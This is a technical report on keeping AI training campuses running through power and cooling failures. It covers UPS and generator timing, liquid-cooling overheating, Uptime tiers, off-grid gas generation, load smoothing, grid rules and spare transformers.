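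A standby syncer at another site costs little compared with the chips. Every learner already has a recent copy of the weights, so the standby mainly needs the outer optimizer's momentum. For 2 trillion parameters at four bytes each, the momentum takes up 8 terabytes.

Another option is "gossip" training, which has no center. Each machine averages its weights with its neighbors' and drops any neighbor that does not respond in time. Aljbab and Barrak found that such a system kept running after losing one of its eight GPUs. It even processed 17.9% more data per second, but the model did not learn measurably faster. Tests this small provide little evidence about how gossip training would work among large sites.

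A cut link can isolate a site that still works perfectly. If the operator then starts a standby syncer on the far side of the cut, two versions of the model will diverge, and a quorum of one does not prevent this. The standard remedy in distributed computing is to let only the side with more than half of the sites continue the official run. With two sites, neither side has a majority, so the operator needs a small server at a third location to break the tie.

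Work done in isolation is also hard to merge. The weighting formula would give a learner that had trained alone for 2,400 steps about 100 times the weight of one that had trained for 24. To avoid this, the published recovery procedure has a learner that was isolated for too long copy the current model from a healthy one, which discards the training it did alone.

That copy needs a fast link. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, the weights and the optimizer's averages come to 24 terabytes at four bytes per number. The procedure allows 24 steps for the transfer before the other learners have to wait. At 20 seconds per step, the link must carry 400 gigabits per second, six times what the fragments need, on top of the normal traffic. If an operator sizes the links only for everyday training, bringing in a replacement site will be slow.

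Training at several sites still requires checkpoints, because a corrupted update can reach every learner within minutes. Douillard and colleagues keep checkpoints for extreme failures, and each checkpoint omits any learner that is down when it is saved. Every learner site holds the complete weights, so each additional site increases the risk of theft.

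## Redundant power and cooling and the Uptime tiers

Chips stop when their site loses power or coolant, whether a training run uses one site or several. Operators of cloud data centers try to prevent this with batteries, generators and spare cooling equipment. Some builders of training halls leave out much of that equipment because a run can restart from a checkpoint after a short stop and lose little work.

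### The first minutes without grid power

A server can run for only about 20 milliseconds on the energy stored in its own power supply. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), with batteries and power electronics, powers the servers until the generators are ready. In the usual large design, current always passes through the UPS. One converter turns the grid's alternating current into direct current, and a second turns it back. The batteries connect between the two, so when the grid fails they feed the second converter without interrupting power to the servers.

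Many disturbances end within a second or two. Conference slides from NERC (2026), which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describe a UPS that returns to the grid quickly if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds, or within a quarter of a second if the loss was nearly complete. After a longer dip, it waits for one second of stable voltage and then shifts the load back over 10 seconds.

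If the grid stays down, the generators start. Operators usually delay the start by 3 to 5 seconds, because starting the engines at every flicker wears them out. A single standby generator can deliver usable power within 10 seconds of an outage, according to Kaderbhai and LaLiberte's *Standby Power* (2015). Several generators must also synchronize their alternating currents before they can share a load, and they reach full power in 10 to 15 seconds, according to Mission Critical Magazine's *Power bumps and generator starts*. A transfer switch then disconnects the site from the grid and connects it to the generators, which also recharge the batteries.

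The batteries therefore need to last only about 15 seconds if everything works, but they are sized to last longer in case an engine doesn't start. Agee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* reports that the usual runtime fell from 30 minutes in 2010 to about 5 in large data centers built in 2026, and that the major standards prescribe no duration. The shorter runtime reduces the battery capacity needed for a 100 MW load from 50 megawatt-hours to about 8. Five minutes is enough time to retry starting the engines several times, but rarely enough for a technician to find and repair a fault.

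On October 20, 2026, one of Google's London zones lost power after a fault in a programmable controller kept the emergency generators from taking the load and the batteries ran out, according to Google Cloud (2026). In March 2025, a Google zone in Ohio lost grid power and its UPS then failed, disrupting services for more than six hours, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*. Power is still the leading cause of serious outages, and Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) attributes most of these to the UPS systems, transfer switches and generators meant to prevent them.

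### When the coolant stops

Davis and Bizo (2023) explain in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* that most data centers save money by connecting the computers to the UPS but not the cooling. When the power fails, the cooling stops until it restarts on generator power, which can take up to a minute. An air-cooled hall warms up a little in that time, without harm. Liquid-cooled chips can overheat much sooner, because each produces far more heat and the cold plate on top of it holds little coolant.

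*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes a test on a rack of 14 liquid-cooled servers. The researchers switched off both pumps in the loop that reaches the chips and recorded when the processors began to throttle, which means cutting their own speed to limit heat. Processors rated at 160 watts and running at full load throttled after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C and 34 seconds at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, they lasted 56 and 82 seconds, respectively.

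Chips for AI training can draw 1,000 watts or more. A 1,000-watt chip gives off as much heat in under 4 seconds as a 160-watt processor does in 23 seconds (about 3,700 joules). The comparison is crude because newer cold plates differ and hotter chips start closer to their limit. Measurements are scarce. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the US association of heating and cooling engineers, notes that nobody has published acceptable rates of temperature rise for high-density processors after a cooling failure. ASHRAE invited proposals for tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip, due in December 2025.

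| Cooling method | Time until computing suffers |
|---|---|
| Air | At least a minute, often several (ASHRAE) |
| Servers immersed in a tank of liquid | Minutes (Davis and Bizo) |
| Cold plates in which the coolant boils | 30 to 60 seconds (Davis and Bizo) |
| Ordinary cold plates, 160-watt processors | 23 to 34 seconds at full load (Alkharabsheh and colleagues) |
| Ordinary cold plates in general | Seconds (Davis and Bizo) |

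Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives an even shorter time, under one second for a high-power chip. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But even if the time were several seconds, generators that need 10 to 15 seconds would be too slow.

A UPS that powers the chips but not the coolant pumps can be worse than no UPS, because the chips keep heating coolant that no longer moves. With no UPS, the chips and pumps stop together when the power fails, so the heating ends too. Overheating chips throttle or shut down to protect themselves, though Davis and Bizo also list chip damage as a possible result. Throttling on even a few chips would slow an entire synchronous training run.

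Cooling pumps take little power to run. Vertiv says a UPS of 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes can carry the pumps for 4 MW of cooling, or roughly 2 to 3% of the load. It recommends a separate UPS for the pumps, because the surge of current their motors draw at startup can trip a UPS built for computers.

The pumps only move heat away from the chips, and the chillers outside may still be restarting. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends tanks of coolant on both the loop that reaches the chips and the loop that carries heat out of the hall. To absorb a heat load P for a time t while warming by ΔT, a tank needs the volume

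$$V = \frac{P\,t}{\rho c\,\Delta T}$$

where ρc, the heat that a cubic meter of water takes up per degree, is about 4.2 million joules. For 100 MW, one minute and 10 degrees, V is about 143 cubic meters, a tank 6 meters across and 5 meters high. Five minutes would take about 715 cubic meters.

Spare pumps protect well against failures caused by wear. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off one of two pumps, about 68% of the flow remained, and ASHRAE notes that a partial pump failure does much less harm than a complete one. Leaks are harder to guard against. Davis and Bizo say a water leak inside a server gives effectively no warning, and repairing it probably means shutting down everything on the same loop.

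A data center can take far longer to restart than to overheat. On July 15, 2026, the voltage at a data center in the Netherlands dropped for 3 milliseconds and a utility breaker reacted. Google Cloud (2026) traces a cooling failure there to this event, and some Google Cloud services were down for almost 15 hours.

### N, N+1 and 2N

Uptime Institute (2020), which advises on and certifies data centers, defines N as the number of units needed to meet the load. N+1 adds one spare, and 2N is two complete sets. With 2N, each server usually has two power cords, one from each set, so it keeps running if either set fails.

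Two cheaper designs use shared reserve capacity. In a 4N/3 design, each of four units can carry a third of the load, so any three are enough. In a "catcher" design, several halls share a reserve block, which takes over when one of them loses its own supply.

| Arrangement | Installed capacity, as a share of the load | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | No failures |
| N+1, with ten units needed | 110% | Any one unit |
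| Catcher, one block for five halls | 120% | The supply of any one hall |
| 4N/3 | 133% | Any one of the four units |
| 2N | 200% | Either complete set |

A single spare generator greatly reduces the risk that random faults will leave a hall short of power. If a hall needs ten generators and each starts 99% of the time, all ten start 90.4% of the time. With an eleventh, at least ten start 99.5% of the time. But if all eleven depend on one controller that fails 1% of the time, the figure falls to 98.5%, and failures become about three times as common. Adding more generators cannot raise the figure above 99%.

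The same thing happens with two complete supplies. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, both are out for

$$0.001^2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 32 \text{ seconds a year}$$

Now let β be the share of failures that take out both supplies, as in the common-cause formula at the start. With β = 5%,

$$\beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000009$$

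and the expected outage grows to about 27 minutes a year, of which all but half a minute comes from common causes.

| Share of failures that hit every supply | Two supplies | Three supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 5% | 26.8 minutes | 26.3 minutes |
| 10% | 53.0 minutes | 52.6 minutes |

Common causes dominate when β exceeds p, which here means when more than one failure in a thousand affects both supplies. Few real pairs of supplies are independent enough to avoid this, and two feeds from the public grid are not, because a single disturbance can reach both. PJM, a US grid operator, reports that the failure of one line in Northern Virginia led data centers with a combined load of 2,970 MW to disconnect from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

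Identical settings can also cause many data centers to leave the grid at once. NERC's *Incident Review* of a similar event in 2024 found that data centers had moved to backup power to protect their equipment. Power Magazine explains that many had a control that typically switches the site to backup after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

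### What the four tiers require

Uptime Institute introduced its tiers in the mid-1990s, and they are now the most widely used classification of data centers. The table combines the descriptions in Uptime Institute (2021) with a summary by the engineering company Siemens.

| Tier | Capacity | Main power paths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, basic capacity | N | One | A UPS, a generator and dedicated cooling cover grid failures |
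| II, redundant capacity | N+1 | One | Some equipment can fail or undergo maintenance without a stop |
| III, concurrently maintainable | N+1 | One active, one alternate | Staff can shut down any component for maintenance without stopping the computers |
| IV, fault tolerant | N after any failure | Two active | A single failure of equipment or of a path doesn't reach the computers |

Tier IV also requires continuous cooling and compartmentalization, which means placing the redundant systems in separate enclosures so that a fire in one doesn't spread to the other. The tiers describe results, so an owner can choose any design that achieves them. Duplicating all power and cooling is one way to reach Tier IV, and the standard doesn't require spare chips. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) equates fault tolerance with duplicating the entire system, including the AI hardware,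 which is more than Tier IV requires.

The equipment has to be permanent and on site. Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications* notes that the standard treats the public grid as an economical alternative to on-site generation, not as a reliable source. Even a very dependable grid connection therefore cannot replace the generator that Tier I requires.

The main difference between Tier II and Tier III is how they handle planned work, which causes many outages. In March 2026 the AI cloud company Nebius lost several racks during maintenance by its power provider, and further unannounced interruptions followed over the next hours. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) explains that the site was running on a temporary power arrangement at the time.

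Vendors often attach availability percentages to the tiers. HPE's *Data Center Tiers* gives 99.982% for Tier III and 99.995% for Tier IV, or 1.6 hours and 26 minutes of downtime a year. Uptime Institute removed all references to expected downtime from its standard in 2009. It says the current version assigns no availability predictions to the tiers because the way staff run a site can matter as much as its design, and it attributes more than 70% of downtime to human error. It also finds that builders implement more than 85% of data center designs incorrectly, so it certifies drawings and finished buildings separately and ends the building inspection by cutting the power.

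### Why some training halls have less backup

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generation, UPS or dual-corded power distribution for its GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose the location for its resilient grid supply and that the site can reach 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%. By the definitions above, the power supply to the GPUs would not meet even Tier I.

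For training, the number of interruptions can matter more than the availability percentage. An availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. If restarting and repeating steps takes another 30 minutes after each outage, a single 53-minute outage delays training by 83 minutes, while 53 one-minute outages delay it by a total of more than 27 hours.

A rough calculation shows why an operator with a good grid connection might still accept this. Suppose the computing time at a 100 MW site is worth $1 billion a year, or about $114,000 an hour. Full backup costs $50 million and lasts 15 years, or $3.3 million a year before interest and maintenance. If the UPS wastes 3% of the power passing through it, it loses about 26,000 megawatt-hours a year, which adds $1.6 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Backup would then have to prevent about 43 hours of lost training a year to pay for itself,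 while four one-hour stops would cost less than half a million dollars.

*Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) describes specialized AI cloud companies that choose something in between, using 4N/3 or catcher designs and reserving UPS and generators for storage, networking and the systems that manage the cluster. This protects checkpoints on disk but not those in memory. One minute of battery power for the GPUs and pumps could be enough to write a last checkpoint, and would require a fifth of the battery capacity needed for five minutes.

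Loizeau estimates that these companies build at roughly half the usual capital cost per megawatt. Lower redundancy explains only part of the saving, because denser racks also need less building space, warmer coolant often makes chillers unnecessary, and factories assemble much of the equipment. Loizeau doesn't separate these effects, and Uptime Institute says only that cost and complexity rise with the tier, so it is hard to give a reliable price for moving up each tier. The capacity table is a better guide for a single system. If ten units carry the load, moving from N+1 to 2N adds equipment with capacity equal to 90% of the load.

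But a week without computing would cost the site in the example $19 million, so one such week every four years would be enough to justify full backup. In early 2024, prolonged outages at Applied Digital, which then served cryptocurrency miners and had no redundant power, led to more than $60 million in lost production. Uptime Institute cites this case in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026) and expects most builders of large AI sites to keep their redundancy, because computing equipment costs so much more than the power systems that support it.

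Planned maintenance can also be expensive. In *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments*, O'Neil (2025) reports that data center operators and Uptime Institute warn that a site below Tier III could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity during required maintenance. Three weeks would cost the example site $58 million. A second power or cooling path that lets staff work on the first may therefore be a better investment than batteries for every GPU.

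The case for redundancy is stronger when a hall serves users. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* finds that many new AI sites are adopting full 2N redundancy, largely because of the growth in serving. A hall built cheaply for training may need expensive changes before it can serve users well.

### Damage to both supply paths

Tier IV covers one failure at a time. It doesn't certify that a building can withstand an explosion, that a saboteur can't reach the equipment, or that the computers will keep running if both supply paths are damaged at once. Two complete power systems with a wall between them can meet the standard, but a fire crew may still shut off both, as happened in the UAE.

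Other rules do little to fill the gap. *Securing the Stack* finds no federal baseline for the physical security of US data centers, and the Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the most common security standards were not written for AI training sites.

Distance between the two paths helps protect against fires, floods and single explosions. The grid feeds can come from different substations and enter on opposite sides of the site. Each path can have its own building for switchgear, batteries and generators, its own cable trench, and a controller that doesn't share software with the other. Cooling needs the same separation, with two plants in separate yards and valves that close off a damaged loop before it drains the intact one. If these measures lowered β from 5% to 1%, the expected joint outage in the earlier example would fall from 27 minutes a year to 6.

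If a site already has two full sets of equipment, separating them is cheap when designers plan for it from the start. A 100 MW site costs roughly $900 million without chips, at the building costs Epoch AI assumes for its 23-site design. Even at $5 million, an extra kilometer of buried power line would add only about 0.6% to that, and the longer cable would waste around 0.1% of the power it carries. Separate buildings, longer coolant pipes and extra land cost more, and moving equipment apart after construction would mean long shutdowns.

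An N+1 site has one spare generator, not a full second set that could be housed separately. If it needs ten generators and divides its eleven between two yards, losing a yard leaves five or six, enough for about half the load. That might be unacceptable in a cloud hall full of customers, but a training run can restart on half its chips if the surviving generators can still power those chips and their cooling. Where a site has two power paths, they have to meet at the racks, so a direct hit on the hall can still destroy the chips while both power supplies are working.

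## On-site generation, fuel and running without the grid

An earthquake, a war or the loss of a substation can cut a campus off from the grid for weeks. Most backup systems cover much less time. The Uptime tiers, for example, require only 12 hours of fuel on site.

### Fuel for one gigawatt

A large diesel generator typically burns 0.25 to 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. A steady load of 1 gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, which takes 6.0 to 6.5 million liters of diesel. At 30,000 liters per road tanker, that is 200 to 216 deliveries a day, or one about every seven minutes. Two days of fuel would fill a tank 32 meters across and 15 meters high. At an assumed price of $1 per liter, the fuel costs more than $6 million a day. A campus with 1 gigawatt of computing hardware needs up to 40% more fuel to cover cooling and electrical losses.

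Air permits are another obstacle. Large diesel engines that just meet the US limit for models without exhaust treatment emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt of these engines emits 100 tons in about 14 hours. With the best exhaust treatment, reaching 100 tons takes five to six days. However, federal rules let emergency engines run for as long as a real emergency lasts.

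Natural gas arrives by pipe, burns more cleanly and costs less. Generating a gigawatt at 40% efficiency takes about 5.7 million cubic meters of gas a day, which costs roughly $0.8 million at $4 per million British thermal units.

Most companies that build gas plants at their data centers do so to get power sooner, not to protect against outages. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, argue that the grid cannot add capacity fast enough, and expect more than half of each year's new data centers to generate their own power by 2028. American Security Project reports that an estimated 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and calls power the main constraint on construction. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt.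 At that rate, a gigawatt site that waits a year for its grid connection gives up at least $10 billion. If it buys generators instead of waiting, they are its main power supply and may have no backup.

### Leaving the grid and returning to it

A site with a grid connection and enough generators of its own can disconnect and keep running, which engineers call islanding. A typical sequence has six steps:

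1. Relays at the grid connection measure voltage and frequency. They have to distinguish a brief dip, which the batteries can cover, from a real loss of supply.
2. If the grid is gone, the main breaker opens, usually within about a tenth of a second. Otherwise the site's generators would try to power the surrounding area and shut down from overload.
3. The generators, which had been following the grid's frequency, now have to set it themselves. They adjust their fuel to hold the frequency and their magnetic fields to hold the voltage. A battery with suitable electronics can set both for the other units to follow.
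4. If the generators cannot meet the load, a controller disconnects part of it in an order that the operator has chosen in advance.
5. If the generators have stopped, the site needs a "black start". A battery or small diesel engine powers the first turbine's pumps, controls and starter motor. That turbine then energizes the switchgear so that others can join. Cooling comes back before the chips, and the halls return one block at a time.
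6. Once the grid is stable, the controller matches the site's voltage, frequency and phase to it, closes the breaker and shifts the load back gradually.

The third step leaves little time. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the spinning generators give up some of their stored energy and slow down. Their frequency f falls at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx \frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{S}$$

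where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall, S the capacity of the running generators, and H the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. With f₀ = 60 hertz, H = 3 seconds and a shortfall of 20%, the frequency falls by 2 hertz per second. Generators often disconnect to protect themselves at around 57 or 58 hertz, so the site has little more than a second to react. A gas turbine usually needs longer than that to raise its output, so batteries have to fill the gap or the controller has to drop load at once.

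Lowering the power limit of every chip by the same amount slows a synchronous run, while disconnecting even a few racks stops it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes Dimmer, software that lowers GPU power limits when a circuit nears its maximum. Power readings usually take about a second to arrive, though some take 4.5 seconds, and servers need up to another second to apply the new limit. That is too slow for the first moments after a site separates from the grid but fast enough for the hours that follow. In one test, Dimmer reduced the average power of low-priority servers by about 7%. Servers fall back to a safe limit if they lose contact with the controller, which would also be a sensible precaution at a site running without the grid.

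### Smoothing the swings of a training run

In a synchronous training run, the chips compute at high power and then wait together for data. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes loads that fall from full power to nearly idle in fractions of a second. Power draw also collapses when a run crashes, and does not recover until the run restarts.

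A sudden change in load barely affects the frequency of a continental grid. When about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected in Virginia in July 2024, the frequency of the whole eastern grid rose by less than 0.05 hertz. On an islanded system with 1,000 MW of generators, losing 200 MW of load would raise the frequency by 2 hertz in the first second if nothing responded.

Repeated swings in demand can also damage the generators. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) explains that sudden steps in demand can make generator shafts twist back and forth at their natural frequency. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says training loads speed up fatigue in turbine shafts and other parts that take a long time to replace. Such damage may already have happened at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. According to Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15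 Turbines and Ran 35*, a CNBC documentary reported that the load there was destroying the gas turbines, so the company returned to the grid and kept gas and batteries as backup. This account is secondhand. The company's second Memphis site later ran largely on its own power, so the problem can evidently be managed.

One remedy is to put storage between the chips and the generators. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that stores and releases energy automatically. When a rack's power drops by 80%, the grid sees a gradual decline over 30 seconds or more. If every rack in a 1-gigawatt load dropped by 80% at once and storage turned this into a steady 30-second decline, it would have to absorb

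$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 800\ \text{MW} \times 30\ \text{s} = 12{,}000\ \text{MJ} \approx 3.3\ \text{MWh}$$

That is less energy than one large battery container holds, but the storage must take in 800 MW at the start, which requires hundreds of such containers or many small units spread among the racks. It must also keep some capacity free for the next drop in load and some charge for the next rise.

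Batteries wear out with repeated cycling, and a training run with 20-second steps cycles them 4,320 times a day. Supercapacitors tolerate this much better but store little energy. Flywheels also tolerate it, and a heavy one connected directly to the island's power lines slows every change in frequency. Because its energy is proportional to the square of its speed, a 5% drop in frequency releases only about 10% of what it stores. A flywheel connected through power electronics can slow down much further and use most of its energy.

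Where the storage sits affects how well it works. A central battery depends on measurements and commands that arrive with a delay. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) addresses this problem. EasyRider avoids this delay because each rack's hardware responds without waiting for software. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that a battery also serving as backup cannot use all its charge for smoothing.

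That paper's own method needs no extra storage. It slightly delays the start of some training jobs so that their power drops do not coincide. If two jobs each drop by 40 MW together, the site's load falls by 80 MW at once; if one starts a few seconds later, the load falls by 40 MW twice. This does not help when a single run fills the campus. Decoupled DiLoCo would probably help there, because its learners do not wait for one another and their power drops should rarely coincide.

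Software can also keep the chips busy with useless calculations while they wait. The training framework PyTorch has a setting for this whose name includes the words "no powerplant blowup". If the chips would otherwise wait 10% of the time at a fifth of full power, keeping them at full power raises energy consumption by about 9%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* reports a performance loss of under 3% from software smoothing on its cluster, which would add less than three days to a 90-day run.

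### Comparing the sources

The table compares ways to supply a steady 1 gigawatt. The costs are rough estimates for equipment and exclude fuel. Batteries are priced at $200 per kilowatt-hour.

| Source | Endurance | Equipment cost | Delivery time | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | Usually 1 to 3 days, then as long as trucks arrive | $0.5–1 billion | 1 to 2 years | Blocked roads, bad fuel, air permits |
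| Pipeline gas | As long as the gas flows | $1–2.5 billion | Months for mobile units, years for large turbines | The pipeline and its compressors |
| Gas with five days of stored fuel | 5 days without the pipeline | About $0.1 billion more | As for gas, plus tanks | Damage to the tanks, a failed switch between fuels |
| Batteries | 4 hours | $0.8 billion | About a year | Nothing to recharge them |
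| Solar with batteries | Indefinite in good weather | About $8 billion | 2 to 4 years | Several cloudy days, damage across a wide area |
| Small reactors | 1 to 2 years between refuelings | About $15 billion | Early 2030s or later | A safety shutdown, a fault common to all units |

The solar estimate assumes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night and 4 gigawatts of panels, because panels average about a quarter of their rated output. The panels would cover about 100 square kilometers, which makes them hard to destroy all at once, but few campuses have that much land.

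The reactor estimate is based on Ontario's budget of 20.9 billion Canadian dollars for four 300 MW BWRX-300 reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, recently received the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor, also a BWRX-300. TVA has not decided whether to build the reactor, according to DiGangi (2026), *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*.

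A site that generates its own power from pipeline gas depends on the pipeline instead of the grid. Often the two can still fail together, because some compressor stations run on grid electricity. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze gas equipment and power cuts shut down some of what was still working, so gas plants ran short of fuel when the state most needed them. A second pipeline helps only if it draws from a different gas field and doesn't share a compressor station with the first.

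Stored fuel is cheap compared with the plant. Many turbines can burn diesel as well as gas. A five-day diesel reserve for a gigawatt of generation is about 32 million liters, which costs $32 million at the assumed price, plus the cost of the tanks. Spark-ignition gas engines cannot burn diesel. They could use liquefied natural gas, but a gigawatt needs about 9,500 cubic meters a day, plus insulated tanks to store it and equipment to turn it back into gas.

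The size of the generators also determines how much spare capacity an off-grid site needs. In *Dark Gigawatts*, occamedge assumes that each turbine in a 41-turbine plant is out of order 3 to 5% of the time, so one or two are down on an average day, not counting planned maintenance. If the rate is 5% and faults are independent, an operator can count on only 34 of the 41 turbines, or 83% of capacity, 99.9% of the time. With 500 small engines, the figure is about 460, or 92%. Neither figure accounts for a failure of the gas supply, which would stop every unit.

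### What current campuses can run by themselves

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used gas power at its Memphis sites because the grid could not deliver power quickly enough. Its first site, Colossus 1, started in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Cleanview, an energy-data company, puts the site's grid supply at 300 MW and its remaining on-site turbines at about 198 MW. The turbines are therefore about 40% of the site's power capacity, so they could not run the whole site without the grid if it were using most of that capacity. The site also has 119 Tesla Megapack batteries, which hold about 464 MWh in total, or about 3.9 MWh each. That is enough to cover a 300 MW shortfall for about an hour and a half if the batteries' electronics can deliver that much power.

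Colossus 2, by contrast, could on paper run its full load without the grid, and it largely did. Epoch AI puts its computing hardware at 946 MW, which implies about 1,140 to 1,320 MW for the whole site. Gaffney reports that the power plant serving it, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, had about 1,775 MW by July 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the site had relied on its own microgrids and that the local utility supplied less than 160 MW to the company's two Memphis campuses combined.

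That margin may shrink. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reports that regulators counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven in July and that the company has to remove them by July 2027. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines. Voltgrid News gives their capacity as 1.2 gigawatts, which is roughly the site's present load and leaves little spare capacity to cover for turbines under repair.

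The grid may make up the difference. Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported on November 30 that the company and TVA were officially linked. Elon Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but the only TVA approval on record is for "more than 100" megawatts. Large batteries can cover short gaps. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* counts 720 Megapacks at the company's Memphis hub in a July satellite image. At 3.9 megawatt-hours each, they would hold 2.8 gigawatt-hours, enough to run Colossus 2 for about two hours.

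OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, relies mainly on the grid. Its developer, Crusoe, obtained permits for about 360 MW of gas turbines, while Epoch AI puts the computing hardware alone at 824 MW. Unless Crusoe has added much more generation since, the campus can run only about a third of its load without the grid. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranks the Stargate site in Texas among the three best of 22 locations, but the ranking covers overall potential to supply AI, not the ability to run off-grid.

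Newer campuses may have no grid connection. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing hardware and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can produce at least 2,125 MW. If the operator can count on 92% of that, it has about 1,955 MW, just under the 1,960 MW the campus would need at Epoch's higher estimate for cooling and losses. Anthropic plans more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation for its main Texas campus. Because such sites always run without the grid, they have nothing to switch to if their own supply fails.

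### What the grid asks of large loads

When a large site disconnects from the grid to protect itself, it can put other grid users at risk. In Virginia on July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but together they triggered controls that count voltage dips, which disconnected the data centers from the grid. Losing so much load raised the voltage, and grid operators had to bring it down. Developments Today's *Grid planners are confronting a new reliability risk from very large loads* describes a series of similar events in the eastern and Texas grids, each involving the loss of 1,000 MW or more of load.

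In Texas, Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, sets backup-power and disconnection rules for new loads of 75 MW or more. Owners have to tell the grid operator, ERCOT, about backup generators that can carry at least half of their demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can order them to start those generators or reduce demand. Sites that connect after 2025 also need equipment that lets the utility cut their power when it has to cut off other customers, and a site without generators would then have to stop training.

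NERC went further in May 2026 with an alert at its highest level. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* says it was only the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They should:

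- collect accurate models of each site, including its UPS settings and on-site generation
- study what happens if many sites disconnect at once
- review a site again when it grows or changes its use
- test new sites at full load, at no load and with the voltage 10% above and below normal
- make sure that ordinary line faults do not cut off computing loads
- install instruments that record how each site responds to a fault
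- set up direct communication with site operators

Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the actions. The fifth action excludes load that customers disconnect themselves, which was the problem in Virginia. For such load, NERC's alert only calls for grid companies to work with customers "where possible" so that sites stay connected through brief dips.

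Large computing sites could face binding grid rules. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to register them and make them subject to reliability standards. The draft covers sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and have over 1 MW of computing equipment, which would include every frontier training campus on the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations for connection rules that would limit the size and frequencies of swings in a site's demand. If such limits are adopted, the equipment that smooths power when a site runs without the grid would also be useful every day, which would make it easier to justify.

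### Spare transformers

The transformers at a campus substation can be harder to replace than the generators. A large transformer weighs hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build it to order, which helps explain why lead times exceed two years.

Suppose four transformers of 250 MW each serve a 1-gigawatt campus, and one is destroyed. Without a spare, the campus loses a quarter of its grid supply for two years. At $10 million per megawatt-year, the low end of the estimate Gaffney cites, the lost computing is worth up to $5 billion. A fifth transformer might cost $10 million. A spare that is already installed and connected can take over within minutes or hours, but one in storage can take weeks to move, install and test.

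An installed spare should stand behind a fire wall or in a separate yard, because transformers contain tons of flammable oil and a fire can spread from one to the next. Storing the spare at another location is safer against an attack, but the site then needs a road or railway that can carry the transformer's weight. A solar storm could overload several transformers at once, and a single spare could replace only one of them.

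Companies can share spares if their transformers have the same voltages and similar dimensions. Grid Assurance, a US company, stores transformers for utilities that subscribe. The Edison Electric Institute's program requires member utilities to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack, if the president has declared an emergency. A data center that owns its substation may belong to neither scheme. According to Voltgrid News, TVA expects SpaceXAI to build the lines and transformers for its own connection. Owners that do this generally have to arrange their own spares.

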